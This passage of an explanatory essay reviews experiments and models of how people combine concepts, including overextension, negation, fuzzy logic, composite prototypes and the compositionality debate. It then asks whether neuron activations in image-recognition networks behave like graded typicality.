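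Three more experiments followed, with 64, 32 and 32 students. They used red and orange instead of blue and green, and replaced intelligence, on which people had disagreed widely, with whether the face looked like an adult or a child. The table gives the number of overextensions, then the number of underextensions.

| Experiment | Coloured letters | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 to 46 | 239 to 51 |
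| 2, standard pictures | 82 to 65 | 130 to 62 |
| 2, extra clear examples | 77 to 72 | 184 to 59 |
| 3 | 93 to 43 | 197 to 60 |
| 4 | 137 to 126 | 233 to 110 |

Experiment 2 tested whether people accept doubtful cases because the combination is rare and they want to say yes more often. If so, overextension should fall when more pictures clearly fit the combination. Half of the students therefore saw 14 additional pictures that clearly fitted, so that yes was a suitable answer for about half of all their pictures. Overextension barely changed with the letters and rose with the faces. Experiment 3 tested whether a difference in wording was responsible. Until then, people had chosen between two named categories for the single properties ("red or orange?") but answered yes or no for the combination. Overextension did not decrease when every question required a yes or no.

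The faces produced clear overextension in every experiment, but Hampton counts it as present for the letters in only two of the four. In Experiment 2, 28 people made more overextensions than underextensions with the letters and 27 did the reverse, which is what changes of mind alone would produce. Hampton had tentatively expected a stronger effect for the faces. Several parts of a face vary independently, which makes the faces more like members of everyday categories such as fruit or furniture, whereas the letters vary only in angle and colour. But the two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the faces' greater complexity caused the stronger effect.

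Experiment 4 tested for compensation, that is, whether a better letter can make up for a borderline colour. Under a logical AND, once a shape clearly counts as an H, only its colour should decide whether it is a red H. Hampton used pictures with a clear letter (at least 97% agreement) and a colour near the border between red and orange. For each person, he compared the pictures they had rated as better examples of the letter with those they had rated as worse. Nine people accepted the better letters more often as members of the combination, one person did the reverse, and the other 22 leaned neither way.

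The result was similar for faces that clearly looked like adults or children but had an uncertain expression. Fifteen people favoured the faces that looked like more typical adults or children, and six favoured the less typical ones. But a better example of a colour did not make up for a shape midway between A and H (eight people against nine), and a more typical expression did not make up for an uncertain age (six against ten).

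This is weak evidence for compensation, which appeared for only one property in each set. The result for age is also significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Still, it is a problem for the idea that people decide about the colour and the letter separately and then apply AND. Hampton allows that they might make two decisions, but then the outcome of one would have to influence the other. He speculates that colour and facial expression are such familiar distinctions that people hardly notice differences within a category, so a purer red does not help a picture qualify.

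### Word order and dominance

People give more weight to whichever category comes second in a combined concept, even though "sports which are games" and "games which are sports" logically describe the same set. In Chater and colleagues' first experiment, items that participants had rated −2 for A and +3 for B received an average rating of 0.47 as "an A which is a B". Items they had rated +3 for A and −2 for B averaged −0.79. Intersection would exclude both kinds of item, but on average participants rated the first kind as slightly inside the combined category.

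To measure the effect of order, Hampton predicted each item's average rating in a combination from a weighted sum of its average ratings in the two parts, plus a term for their product. The equations accounted for 93% of the variation on average. Each of the 12 categories carried more weight when it came second than when it came first. The effect looks weaker in yes-or-no answers. Chater and colleagues counted 61 overextensions of the first category and 48 of the second, but the difference was not statistically reliable. When they asked about three categories at once, the counts for the three positions were 48, 48 and 47.

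Some categories also carry more weight than their partners regardless of their position in the phrase, which Hampton calls dominance. In the 1997 experiment, the dominant categories had an average weight of 0.68, and their partners 0.43. The same six categories had dominated in 1988, with different items and participants. Gert Storms and colleagues also found dominance in separate studies. Dominance therefore probably comes from the categories rather than from the particular list of items tested.

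Smith, Osherson and colleagues had proposed that people judge typicality by similarity but judge membership by a definition at the core of each concept. If so, order and dominance should affect how typical people find an item but have little or no effect on how many people accept it as a member. Hampton found that both affected acceptance too. For most items, the share of people who accepted the item in the combined category was a compromise between the shares for the two single categories, and it never exceeded the larger by more than 2.5 percentage points. The guppy effect, in which something fits the combination better than it fits either part, was therefore practically absent from judgments of membership.

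### OR and NOT

Under logical OR, anything that belongs to one category also belongs to the combination, so every fruit is "a fruit or a vegetable". In *Disjunction of natural concepts*, Hampton (1988) tested whether people follow this rule, using 40 Stanford students and eight pairs of categories, each with 24 items. The students judged the single categories first and the combination a week later. They excluded from the combination 17% of the items they had placed in exactly one category and 5% of those they had placed in both. They also included 23% of the items they had placed in neither.

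Changes of mind can explain the last of these figures, even though it seems the most illogical. Hampton calculated how many inconsistencies to expect if people applied OR correctly but sometimes revised their judgments about the single categories. Assuming a 50% chance that each earlier judgment carried over, he predicted that people would include 27% of the items they had placed in neither category, but leave out only 8% of those in one category and 1% of those in both. Underextension was well above these predictions, but overextension was not.

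In a second experiment, 40 students in London made the judgments in separate groups of ten. Underextension appeared again for six of the eight pairs, as people accepted "A or B" less often than the more widely accepted of the two categories. But they overextended "fruits or vegetables". On average, 65% of people accepted an item in the combination, compared with 52% for whichever single category suited it better. In Hampton's example, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, so logically no more than half should have accepted it as one or the other, but 90% did. Hampton suspects that people treat fruits and vegetables as the only two options, which may be why so many accepted the mushroom.

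Negation produced larger departures from logic than conjunction did. People can't sensibly rate how typical something is of "not weapons", because that category includes unrelated things such as clouds and days of the week, so Hampton used phrases such as "tools which are not weapons". These phrases have the same AND NOT form as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Logically, the share of people who accept something as a tool but not a weapon can't exceed the share who call it a tool or the share who deny that it is a weapon. It exceeded this limit for 69% of the items, and the average was about 14 percentage points too high.

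In the most striking case, 80% of one group said that a tree house is a building, but everyone in another group called it "a dwelling which is not a building". If people were consistent across the two questions, at most 20% would have called it that. For 12% of the items, most people in one group accepted the item as "an A which is a B", while most people in another accepted it as "an A which is not a B". Two comparable groups could not both have such majorities if a fixed definition of B determined their answers.

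### Do people reinterpret the words?

A defender of Boolean composition could reply that perhaps people do take an intersection, but of different sets from the ones they had in mind when they judged the categories separately. The word "sport" might cover more in "a game which is a sport" than it does alone. Chater and colleagues similarly proposed that people may relax their standards for each category when they have to satisfy several. A director who wants a tall, handsome, blond actor with a Scottish accent and a good memory will likewise soon settle for sandy hair and average height, because few people meet every requirement.

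If so, more categories should produce more overextension. Chater and colleagues tested this with 36 people in three groups. Everyone began by judging single categories such as "food", "plant" and "flavouring". In the second session, the first group judged the three categories separately again, the second judged a pair and the remaining category, and the third judged all three in combination. To compare the groups on the same triple, the researchers joined the separate answers of the first two groups with AND. They counted 34 overextensions in the first group, 53 in the second and 117 in the third, while underextensions stayed between 19 and 32.

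The increase fits relaxed standards, though other accounts of combination may predict it too. Negation is harder to reconcile with the idea that words simply gain a wider meaning in a phrase. If "building" covered more than usual in "a dwelling which is a building", then with the same wide meaning, fewer things should count as "a dwelling which is not a building". But Hampton found that people overextended both phrases. To let doubtful cases into both, the word would have to widen in the positive phrase and narrow in the negative one.

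People might well adjust what they count as a "building" to fit the phrase around the word. But their judgments would still not be Boolean, because the extensions of the separate concepts would no longer determine the extension of the combined one. People would still be intersecting sets, but the sets would change with the phrase, so intersection would no longer be useful for predicting their judgments.

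### How far the effect reaches

Overextension also occurs beyond nouns joined by "which is a". Chater and colleagues still found it with the plainer wording "a weapon and a tool", and Jönsson's *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* (2015) used a new method and found a very strong effect when people judged combinations of verbs. The effect also varies by concept. In Chater and colleagues' triple combinations, people overextended "pet" 22 times, "predator" twice and "bird" not at all. They would accept a bird as "a pet and a bird" even if they had not called it a pet, but would not accept a pet that was not a bird.

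A vague boundary allows people to judge membership inconsistently, but something else determines whether they do. Vagueness could explain the difference between "pet" and "bird", since "bird" has a sharp boundary and "pet" does not. But people never overextended "luxury" either, and few words are vaguer. With Hampton's faces, people disagreed about as much over expression as over age, but overextended age considerably more.

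Hampton illustrates intersection with "a triangle which is red", the usual example of a combination that follows logic, but these experiments did not test it. The coloured letters come closest, and overextension was unreliable with them even though many of the pictures were deliberately ambiguous. In the first experiment, where the letters did show overextension, people seldom accepted a clearly wrong colour. Pictures with a borderline colour drew an average of 2.3 overextensions of colour from the 48 people, compared with 0.5 for pictures with a clearly wrong colour. Intersection should therefore predict people's answers almost perfectly for ordinary red triangles, which have an unmistakable colour and shape. The same is probably true of white tables, so a neuron that fits "white AND table" does not necessarily combine concepts more strictly than people do.

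Concepts with a legal definition, such as "British citizen", are also good candidates for intersection, although these experiments included none. "Sport" has no definition that settles every case. In 2015, for example, the English Bridge Union argued in the High Court that bridge should count as a sport.

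## Which rules explain how people combine prototypes?

People's judgments about combined concepts often break the rules of logic, but Hampton could predict them closely from judgments about the parts. Researchers have tried to explain this regularity in two ways. Some calculate an item's score for the combination directly from its scores for the two parts. Others suppose that people merge their descriptions of the parts into a new description and then judge how well the item fits it. Hampton and Jönsson call the first route extensional, because it uses only the concepts' extensions, and the second intensional, because it uses their content, or intension.

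### Calculating from degrees of membership

In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose an item belongs to category A to degree 0.9 and to category B to degree 0.4. Zadeh suggested calculating its degree of membership in "A and B" as either the minimum of the two numbers, 0.4, or their product, 0.36. Hampton later suggested the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, here 0.6.

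- Minimum: the lower of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.4
- Product: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Geometric mean: √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6

All three rules agree with classical logic when every degree is 0 or 1. They differ for degrees between 0 and 1, where only the geometric mean gives the combination a higher score than the weaker part.

Zadeh's rules can work when the two statements concern different things. Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* cites a 1977 study by Gregg Oden, in which a fuzzy rule predicted how true people found statements like "a penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit". But in 1981 Osherson and Smith showed that the rules fail when both concepts describe the same thing. An apple with stripes is a better example of a "striped apple" than of an "apple". This is impossible under the minimum rule, because the score for "striped apple" can never exceed the score for "apple", and the product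 rule usually gives an even lower score.

Hampton argues in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* that the geometric mean comes closest to people's ratings of phrases like "sports which are games". It excludes clear non-members because a score of 0 for either part gives 0 for the whole. An ordinary average of 1 and 0 would give 0.5. The geometric mean also gives 0.5 to an item that scores 0.5 on both parts, which fits Hampton's finding that items on the borderline of both categories were also on the borderline of the combination.

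If membership requires a score of at least 0.5, the geometric mean produces overextension. The item that scores 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B is not a B, but its combined score of 0.6 makes it an "A and B". The geometric mean also produces compensation, because the item's high score for A makes up for its low score for B. If it scored only 0.6 for A, its combined score would be 0.49 and it would not qualify.

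The product rule misclassifies some items whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an item that scores 0.6 on both parts belongs to both categories, but its product of 0.36 is too low for the combination. Lowering the threshold for combinations to 0.35 would include this item, but also one with scores of 1 and 0.4, which belongs to only one category.

The geometric mean partly fits how people judge combinations with negation. The item is "not B" to degree 0.6, so it is "A and not B" to degree √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.73. Every A either is a B or isn't, so logically the scores for "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the score for A, which is 0.9. With the geometric mean they add up to 1.33, and Hampton found sums well above 1 in people's answers too. But a mean can't be higher than both of its inputs. For the tree house described earlier, 74% of people accepted "dwelling" and 20%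 accepted "not a building". The geometric mean of these is 38%, far below the 100% who accepted the combination.

OR is harder to explain. In one group, 90% accepted a refrigerator as a house furnishing, and in another, 70% accepted it as furniture, but only 58% of a third group accepted it as one or the other. For the mushroom described earlier, 0% accepted it as a fruit, 50% as a vegetable and 90% as one or the other. The refrigerator scored higher than the mushroom on both parts but lower on the combination, so no single formula can fit both cases if higher scores for the parts always produce a higher score for the whole. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but whole pairs of categories differed in the same way.

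Osherson and Smith also found an example that seems to defeat any formula of this kind. An object whose shape is midway between a block and a ball, and which is an equally good example of each, seems a better "round block" than "round ball". But its scores for "block" and "ball" are equal, and its score for "round" is the same in both phrases, so any such formula gives the two phrases the same result. "Round" probably means round for a block in one phrase and round for a ball in the other, just as a large ant is much smaller than a small cat. If so, the score for "round" depends on the noun, and scores for the separate words are not enough.

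### Changing one attribute of the noun

Smith, Osherson and colleagues proposed the selective modification model for adjective-noun phrases in *Combining Prototypes* (1988). They treat the noun's prototype as a list of attributes, such as colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has a weight, which reflects how well it distinguishes members of the category from other things, and votes divided among its possible values. In their illustration, "apple" has 30 colour votes, of which 25 are for red and five for green. The adjective changes only the attribute it refers to. "Brown" moves all 30 colour votes to brown and raises the weight of colour, say from 1 to 2.

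An item's score on an attribute is the number of votes it shares with the prototype, minus the votes that only one of them has, multiplied by the attribute's weight. A brown apple has 30 votes for brown, while the "apple" prototype has 30 votes for other colours, so the brown apple's colour score as an "apple" is 1 × (0 − 30 − 30), or −60. As a "brown apple", its colour score is 2 × (30 − 0 − 0), or 60. Shape and texture add about 6 in both cases, so the total rises from −54 to 66. A typical red apple scores 21 as an "apple" and 66 as a "red apple".

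The model therefore explains why an object can be a better example of the phrase than of the noun, and why the difference is larger when the adjective is unusual for the noun. It also predicts that a brown apple should be about as good an example of "brown apple" as a red apple is of "red apple". This is consistent with the picture experiment described earlier, in which the two kinds of phrase received similar average ratings.

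Smith and colleagues then replaced the invented votes with real ones. They asked 60 students to list the properties of various fruits or vegetables, and counted each mention of a property as a vote for it. Another 30 students rated how well the fruits and vegetables exemplified ten concepts, including "fruit", "red fruit" and "long vegetable". The predictions had an average correlation of about 0.70 with these ratings, and 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases. This is good evidence because the votes came from a different task, although the researchers also adjusted four parameters to fit the ratings. In the best fit, an adjective multiplied the weight of its attribute by about four for fruits and eight for vegetables.

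The model's predictions failed for "white fruit" and "long fruit". Smith and colleagues blame their choice of fruits, since hardly any were white or long. The students also chose coconuts, apples and pears as the best white fruits, even though the instructions asked about the colour of the outside. Some of them may therefore have judged the colour of the inside, an attribute that the model had left unchanged.

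An adjective can also affect attributes other than the one it describes. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore seems to change the expected size as well as the material. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may remember the wooden spoons they have seen. But they say their model can't explain "fake apple", where the adjective cancels much of what makes something an apple. They also say it might not apply to phrases with an explicit "and" or "or", so it leaves "sports which are games" unexplained.

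### Merging two prototypes

According to Hampton's composite prototype model, people interpret phrases of that kind by first pooling the attributes of both concepts. An attribute's importance to the combination is roughly the average of its importance to the two parts, and people drop attributes that are no longer important enough. But an attribute that is necessary for either part stays necessary for the combination. Fish must have gills, for example, so pet fish must have them too.

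People then look for conflicts among the attributes that remain. Most pets have lungs, which conflict with having gills. People drop the lungs because gills are necessary for fish. If two necessary attributes conflict, as in "a fish which is a bird", people may conclude that no such thing exists. Finally, they may add emergent attributes that they remember or that make the description coherent. The table adapts Hampton's example of a guppy.

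| Attribute | Typical pet | Typical fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Domestic | Sea, lake or river | Domestic | Domestic |
| Eaten? | No | Often | No | No |
| Breathing | Lungs | Gills | Gills | Gills |
| Limbs | Four legs | Fins | Fins | Fins |

The guppy matches a typical pet on two attributes and a typical fish on two others, but it matches a typical pet fish on all four. In this model, something can therefore fit a combination better than it fits either part. The model also suggests why this doesn't always happen. The prototypes for pets and fish conflict a lot because few pets are fish. Combining sports and games should change the attributes much less, since many sports are games.

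The model can explain overextension in a similar way. An activity that has too few attributes of a sport to count as one may still share enough attributes with the composite prototype to count as a "sport which is a game".

The model can also explain dominance, the finding that some categories influence judgments of membership in the combination more than their partners do. Suppose one concept has three attributes and another has five, and they share one. The composite then has seven attributes, five of which belong to the second concept, so an item's fit to that concept better predicts its fit to the composite. When people rated the importance of attributes, the dominant categories did have more important attributes than their partners.

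These ratings also supported other parts of the model. A weighted average of an attribute's importance for the two parts predicted its importance for the combination fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.8. For "pets which are birds", the predictions improved when Hampton also considered whether each attribute was consistent with the other category. For example, singing suits a pet much better than migrating does. Attributes that people thought necessary or impossible for one part usually remained so for the combination. One exception was talking, which people considered impossible for birds but not for pet birds.

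The composite prototype model gives the same result as Boolean composition when the attributes it merges are strict requirements, but can depart from it when they are only typical. For example, suppose a bachelor must be an unmarried man and a member of parliament must hold a seat. Merging these requirements gives the concept of an unmarried man who holds a seat, which picks out exactly the people who are both bachelors and members of parliament.

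The model is difficult to turn into precise predictions. Hampton offers a formula for importance that keeps necessary attributes necessary and impossible ones impossible. If *a* and *b* are the importance of an attribute for the two parts, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (necessary), its importance for the combination is *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). When *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4, this gives 0.86, far above the average of 0.65, so the formula departs from the simple averaging that fitted most of the ratings.

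The model describes how people resolve conflicts even less precisely. In a pilot study, Hampton asked people to imagine things such as "a fish that is also a vehicle". Some imagined a saddle on the fish, while others imagined wires implanted in its brain to steer it. Both ideas make sense, but the model does not predict which one a person will choose. It can explain almost any emergent attribute afterwards, so emergent attributes are weak evidence for the model.

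The model is also less developed for OR. Hampton suggests that people might keep only the attributes that both parts share. If every toy block in a set is either large or small, this correctly turns "large red blocks or small red blocks" into "red blocks". But if the set also has medium-sized blocks, "red blocks" wrongly includes the medium red ones.

### Supervaluations and quantum probability

Kamp and Partee (1995) argue in *Prototype theory and compositionality* that many of the problems raised by Osherson and Smith come from fuzzy logic rather than from prototypes. They replace fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, which considers all the reasonable ways of making a vague word precise. If half of the reasonable boundaries for "red" include an orange-red apple, the apple is red to degree 0.5.

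Classical logic applies within each way of drawing the boundaries. No boundary makes the apple both red and not red, so the apple belongs to "red and not red" to degree 0. The minimum rule instead gives 0.5, which treats a contradiction as half true.

The item with degrees of 0.9 and 0.4 belongs to "A and B" to a degree between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on how the boundaries for A and B vary together. It is in B in 40% of the ways of drawing the boundaries and outside A in 10%, so it is in both categories in at least 30% of the ways and at most 40%.

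Supervaluation therefore has the same problem with the striped apple as the minimum rule, because the degree for the combination can't exceed the degree for either part. Kamp and Partee recognise this, and part of their answer is to distinguish concepts whose prototype determines what belongs to them from concepts for which typicality and membership are independent. "Bird" is probably the second kind, since penguins are atypical but fully birds. This distinction could explain how a striped apple can be more typical of the phrase without belonging to it more. But it doesn't explain why people accept chess as a "sport which is a game" after denying that it is a sport, because that concerns membership. In a separate paper, Fodor and Lepore deny that supervaluation can explain how sentences with no truth value have meaning, or that it can preserve classical logic for them.

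Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo instead used the mathematics of quantum probability. They model overextension in both AND and OR by treating a concept as something whose state changes with its context. In a commentary on their work, Hampton welcomes the attention to context but objects that they treat typicality and membership as a single quantity. Some of the averages they modelled also came from only ten people per item, so measurement error might account for some of the effects. Hampton sees no conflict between their equations and the composite prototype model, but wants researchers to connect the equations' parameters to measurable attributes.

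### What each rule predicts

The table uses the same item, with degrees of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. It shows "A and not B" instead of "not B" alone because people find it hard to judge a bare negation such as "not a weapon". If fuzzy logic uses the minimum of the two degrees for "A and B", it uses the maximum for "A or B". If it uses the product for "A and B", it uses the sum of the degrees minus their product for "A or B".

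| Rule | A and B | A or B | A and not B | Emergent attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic, threshold of 0.5 | Not a member | Member | Member | None |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | None |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.54 | None |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | Needs a separate formula | 0.73 | None |
| Supervaluation | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | None |
| Selective modification | Phrase can fit better than noun | No rule | Removes votes for the negated value | None |
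| Composite prototype | Can fit better than either part | Keeps shared attributes, but incomplete | No detailed rule | Yes |

The table omits the quantum models because their predictions depend on parameters fitted to the data. "None" in the last column means the rule itself adds no attributes, though people may still learn some from experience.

The rules differ most clearly in how high the score for "A and B" can go. The minimum, product and supervaluation rules never give a score above that of the weaker part. The geometric mean can exceed the weaker part's score but not the stronger part's. A score above both parts requires something like the composite prototype model or, for adjectives, selective modification.

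To apply these rules to a neural network, a researcher would first have to convert activations into scores between 0 and 1, and the choice of scale could affect the result. If the researcher squares every score, including the combination's, a minimum rule that fitted before still fits, because squaring doesn't change which score is lowest. The product and geometric mean rules also still fit after squaring, but they can fail after other changes, such as adding a constant to every score.

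### Can concepts be prototypes if prototypes don't compose?

Prototypes also face a more general philosophical objection, which starts from people's ability to understand an unlimited number of phrases they have never heard before. Anyone who understands "purple apple" and "red ball" can also understand "red apple" and "purple ball". The usual explanation is compositionality, which means that people can work out a phrase's meaning from what its words mean and how they are combined. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, argue that concepts must compose but prototypes don't, so concepts can't be prototypes. They consider this "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets".

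Their best-known example is the pet fish, with a goldfish in place of the guppy. They conclude that how well something matches the prototypes of the parts doesn't determine how well it matches the prototype of the whole. They also argue that some phrases people understand, such as "isn't a cat" or "pink if it's square", have no prototype.

Fodor proposed instead that concepts are atoms, mental symbols with no internal structure. The concept of a "sport which is a game" would then contain the concepts of a sport and a game, unchanged and joined by AND, so it would apply only to things that are both.

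Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes don't compose in this strict sense, but deny that they need to. They propose a weaker principle, in which the content of a combined concept depends on general knowledge as well as on its parts and structure. On this view, the goldfish example shows only that people use what they know about pet fish. People could still understand an unlimited number of phrases, provided they can apply the same rules repeatedly. The rules of the composite prototype model can be applied this way, for example to "recreations that are games, hobbies, sports and dangerous activities".

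Hampton and Jönsson respond to the example "isn't a cat" by saying that psychologists never claimed that every concept has a prototype. People might also judge whether something isn't a cat by how much it differs from the prototype of a cat. A theorem, for instance, seems a better example of something that isn't a cat than a dog does. Hampton and Jönsson also argue that if concepts are atoms, meaning symbols with no internal structure, they can't explain why "Ice cream loves Mary" is harder to understand than "Mary loves ice cream", since both sentences have the same structure. Knowledge about what can love and be loved would explain the difference, but atoms don't contain that knowledge.

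Hampton and Jönsson use an experiment on modified nouns to answer the objection that the theory predicts nothing if any knowledge can affect the result. People found statements like "young jungle ravens are black" less likely to be true than "ravens are black", so a phrase doesn't inherit everything from its noun. But attributes that people thought more likely for the plain noun were generally also thought more likely for the modified one. This is good evidence that information from the noun's prototype carries over to the phrase, though it doesn't explain where emergent attributes come from.

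In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, Del Pinal argues that Hampton and Jönsson give up too much. For Del Pinal, strict composition requires that every attribute of a phrase's prototype come from the prototypes of its words, and that the same operation apply to every phrase of the same type. Selective modification satisfies both conditions, but people seem to violate the first. In a study by Johnson and Keil, people described an "arctic bicycle" as having spiked tyres, which they did not list as typical of bicycles or of arctic things. Few people have seen an arctic bicycle, so this attribute can't easily come from memory.

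Del Pinal treats prototypes as only one component of concepts, which also include information such as what things are for and where they come from. Context can affect which of this information people select for each word, but after that, general beliefs play no further role in combining the words. Whether this can explain the spiked tyres depends on how much of people's knowledge of ice and grip belongs to the words "arctic" and "bicycle". If a word's prototype could include everything a person knows about the subject, the proposal would hardly differ from Hampton and Jönsson's.

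Another possibility is that logic determines what phrases refer to, while prototypes guide people's judgments. Osherson and Smith defended a version of this view. On this view, chess would be a "sport which is a game" only if it really was a sport, whatever people said. Some intuitions seem to depend on logical form alone. For example, people can accept that a "flug which is also a loki" must be a flug without knowing what either word means. Hampton and Jönsson suggest that people can combine the same prototypes in two ways, either joining them with AND and leaving them unchanged, or merging them. Joining them would explain why it sounds wrong to call chess a sport which is a game but not a sport. Merging them would explain why people nevertheless judge both that chess is a sport which is a game and that it is not a sport.

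But people don't always reject such contradictions when they see them. Hampton found that people tended to exclude blackboards from furniture but include them in school furniture. They then agreed that school furniture could be a type of furniture even though some school furniture was not furniture. If a defender of logical reference calls this a mistake, something other than these judgments has to determine what "furniture" refers to. The law can do this for "British citizen", but it is much less clear what could do it for "furniture" or "sport".

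Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reject Fodor's claim that nearly all concepts expressed by a single word are innate, even that of a carburettor. In one of their arguments, they challenge his alternative to prototypes, the view that most concepts are atoms with no internal structure. Using ideas from computer science, they argue that it must be possible to describe concepts as having internal structure, and that concepts very likely have such structure in the mind. This removes a reason for preferring atoms to prototypes, but it doesn't show that concepts are prototypes, because the structure could instead resemble a short computer program.

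## Does the strength of a neuron's response act like typicality?

Most of the rules for combining concepts start from graded scores, and the only graded score a neuron provides is its activation. If activation worked like typicality, a neuron for birds would respond strongly to robins and more weakly to penguins. The usual formula search can't reveal this pattern, because it treats all activations above the threshold alike and ignores those below it. To look for it, researchers have to examine the weaker activations too and separate poor examples of a concept from things that aren't examples at all.

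### One neuron, two descriptions

The earlier neuron adds a redness score *a* and a squareness score *b* and becomes active when the total exceeds 1.5. We now assume that its activation is the amount above 1.5, and we keep the cut-off of 0.7 for counting as red or as square.

| Redness *a* | Squareness *b* | Total | Activation | Red and square? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
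| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0 | Yes |

As before, the neuron computes AND on the clear cases in the first three rows but not on the borderline cases in the last two.

The same sum is also a measure of similarity. A perfect red square scores 1 on both properties, so any other shape falls short of it by 1 − *a* in redness and 1 − *b* in squareness. The activation can then be rewritten:

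*a* + *b* − 1.5 = 0.5 − [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)]

The activation is 0.5 minus the total shortfall, or zero if the shortfall is more than 0.5. The neuron responds more strongly to shapes that are closer to an ideal red square, and doesn't respond to those that are too far from it. Hampton's account of typicality and membership has the same form, with a threshold on a single scale of similarity. So "computes AND" and "compares shapes with an ideal" can both correctly describe the same mechanism.

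The cut-off for the separate concepts affects how far this neuron seems to depart from logic. The next table assumes that every pair of scores is equally common.

| Cut-off for "red" and "square" | Activating shapes that fail one concept | Red squares that don't activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

The neuron overextends when the cut-off is strict, like the people who accepted chess as a "game which is a sport", and only underextends when the cut-off is lenient. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, it rarely makes either error.

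Clear cases also can't show how much weight each property has. A neuron that adds *a* + 0.6*b* and has a threshold of 1.2 still computes AND when the scores are 0 or 1. But a perfectly red shape needs a squareness above only about 0.33 to activate it, while a perfect square needs a redness above 0.6. This resembles the dominance that Hampton found in people's judgments.

Trained networks may not behave this way. Their earlier layers may already push most scores close to 0 or 1, and their weights may not match the importance people give to different attributes.

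### Five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues examined weaker activations in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they used a clustering algorithm to divide all the activations above zero into five ranges. They then searched for the formula of three concepts that best matched the positions in each range.

The search always returns a formula, even for a neuron that has learned no concepts. To see what such formulas look like, La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. The results were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", sometimes with a common concept such as sky. The researchers called these default labels and counted how often they appeared for 128 neurons in the trained ResNet-18 and 128 in a DenseNet.

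| Range | Default labels, ResNet-18 | Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | Default labels, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% |

In ResNet-18, the formulas fit best for weak activations, where they are least meaningful. They probably fit well there because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, which overlap by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of all positions have an IoU of 0.33. A high IoU for weak activations is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a graded concept, and the comparison with an untrained network is essential.

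The DenseNet layer can output negative numbers, so its activations near zero fall in the middle range, where the default labels are most common. Its strongly negative activations usually have more specific labels. A typicality scale that runs from non-members to ideal members would not obviously predict this, because the things at the bottom of the scale don't need to have anything in common.

Weak activations can still affect the network's output, even when they have default labels. When La Rosa and colleagues removed the lowest activation range in ResNet-18, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other ranges. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off neurons in ResNet-50, the half of the images that activated a neuron least still accounted for about 23% of its total effect.

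La Rosa and colleagues found that, above the lowest activation ranges, weaker activations tended to match general concepts such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones matched more complex objects. They call this progressive specialization. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Other neurons showed no such order, including one that had labels for a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges.

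La Rosa and colleagues judged by hand that about 85% of the 128 neurons were polysemantic across their full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. Both figures depend on people's judgments about which concepts are related, and La Rosa and colleagues describe theirs as subjective and only an indication.

The 85% figure also comes from a stricter test, since a single unrelated label in any range makes a neuron polysemantic. If each of the five ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, about 84% of neurons would have at least one such range. Real ranges aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the figure could rise from 31% to 85% even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones. A simple typicality scale would still require one concept to cover everything a neuron responds to,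 and the 85% figure suggests that this is rare.

### Weak responses and poor examples

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) notes that different people give similar typicality ratings, and that these ratings predict how people perform other tasks. People are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, recall it more often, and more readily assume that what is true of it is true of the whole category. A neuron's activation therefore needs to do more than vary by degree to count as typicality. It should at least rank the members of a category roughly as people do.

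The street neuron doesn't meet this standard. An unpaved alley might be an atypical street, but the sky above a street isn't a street. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weaker activations often occur around whatever produces the strong ones. A convolutional neuron takes in an area around each position, so it may respond weakly next to a street because that area includes part of the street.

The intermediate activations in the surroundings could also be partly an artefact of the method. To compare activations with annotated pixels, researchers have to enlarge the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the image. If they fill the gaps by interpolation, the positions around a strong activation automatically get intermediate values. A neuron that responded equally to every kind of street would then still seem to have a gradient.

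A neuron that Oikarinen and Weng found in ResNet-50 is a better candidate for typicality. It responds mostly to birds, and different kinds of birds activate it to different degrees. If robins were near the top and penguins near the bottom, the order would match people's typicality ratings, but Oikarinen and Weng did not make that comparison. The order could also reflect colour, size or the usual background of each species.

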